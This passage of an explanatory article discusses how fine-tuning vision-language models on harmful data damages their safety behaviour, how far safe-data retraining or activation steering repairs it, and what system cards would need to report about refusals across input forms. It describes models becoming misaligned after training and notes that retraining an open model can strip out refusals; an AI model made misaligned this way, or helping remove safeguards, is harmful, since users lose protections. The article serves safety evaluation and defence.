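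Smaller updates could do damage that a text test would miss. At rank 8, the model scored 39.1 on questions with images but only 1.2 on text questions. The two sets contain different questions, so the images may not account for the whole gap.

The paper also reports that harmful data do serious damage when they make up only 10% of the training set. That claim needs checking because the score for the 10% mixture, 39.12 ± 1.51, is identical to the score for rank 8 with entirely harmful data, possibly because of a copying error.

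Further fine-tuning on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject undid part of the harm, reducing the score from 70.7 to 40.8. Steering the activations away from the harmful direction reduced it to 50.4 at best, and stronger steering at one layer made the replies worse again. The fine-tuning result is discouraging for efforts to fix a badly trained model with a small amount of good data, but this wasn't a standard safety repair, because the safe examples came from one narrow subject and didn't have to include refusals.

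These experiments used one small model, and their misalignment scores on ordinary questions don't measure refusals. They also started from the developer's finished model rather than a repaired one. The missing experiment is to repair a model with VLGuard or a similar dataset, fine-tune it on harmless images for some ordinary purpose, and measure its refusals and over-refusals again. The harmless data should include open-ended questions, since Cao and colleagues found that general instructions weakened refusals much more often than maths problems did.

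As a precaution, developers can repeat the repair after each new round of training, since it is cheap, or add safety examples to the new training data, much as Zong and colleagues did in mixed tuning. A more targeted option, which Cao and colleagues cite from earlier work on text models, is to limit how far training can move activations along the refusal direction. None of these precautions helps if the person retraining an open model wants to remove the refusals.

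### What system cards would need to report

Outsiders can't easily check these properties in a closed model, so they rely partly on system cards, which developers publish to describe a model's abilities and risks. In its 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI at least treats image inputs as a distinct safety question by giving vision its own section under model safety, separate from the one on disallowed content.

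To show whether refusals carry over, a card would have to give results for the same requests in different forms, as Omni-SafetyBench and the grounding study do. Separate scores on unrelated text and image tests can't show this, because one set of requests may be harder than the other. The card would also need refusal rates for harmless requests in each form and results for every kind of output the model can produce.

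Results also have to be tied to a particular version of the model, because refusal rates measured on one version may not hold for another with the same name. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, its coding product, Codex, kept using the July versions, and the updated card distinguishes the versions by month of release.
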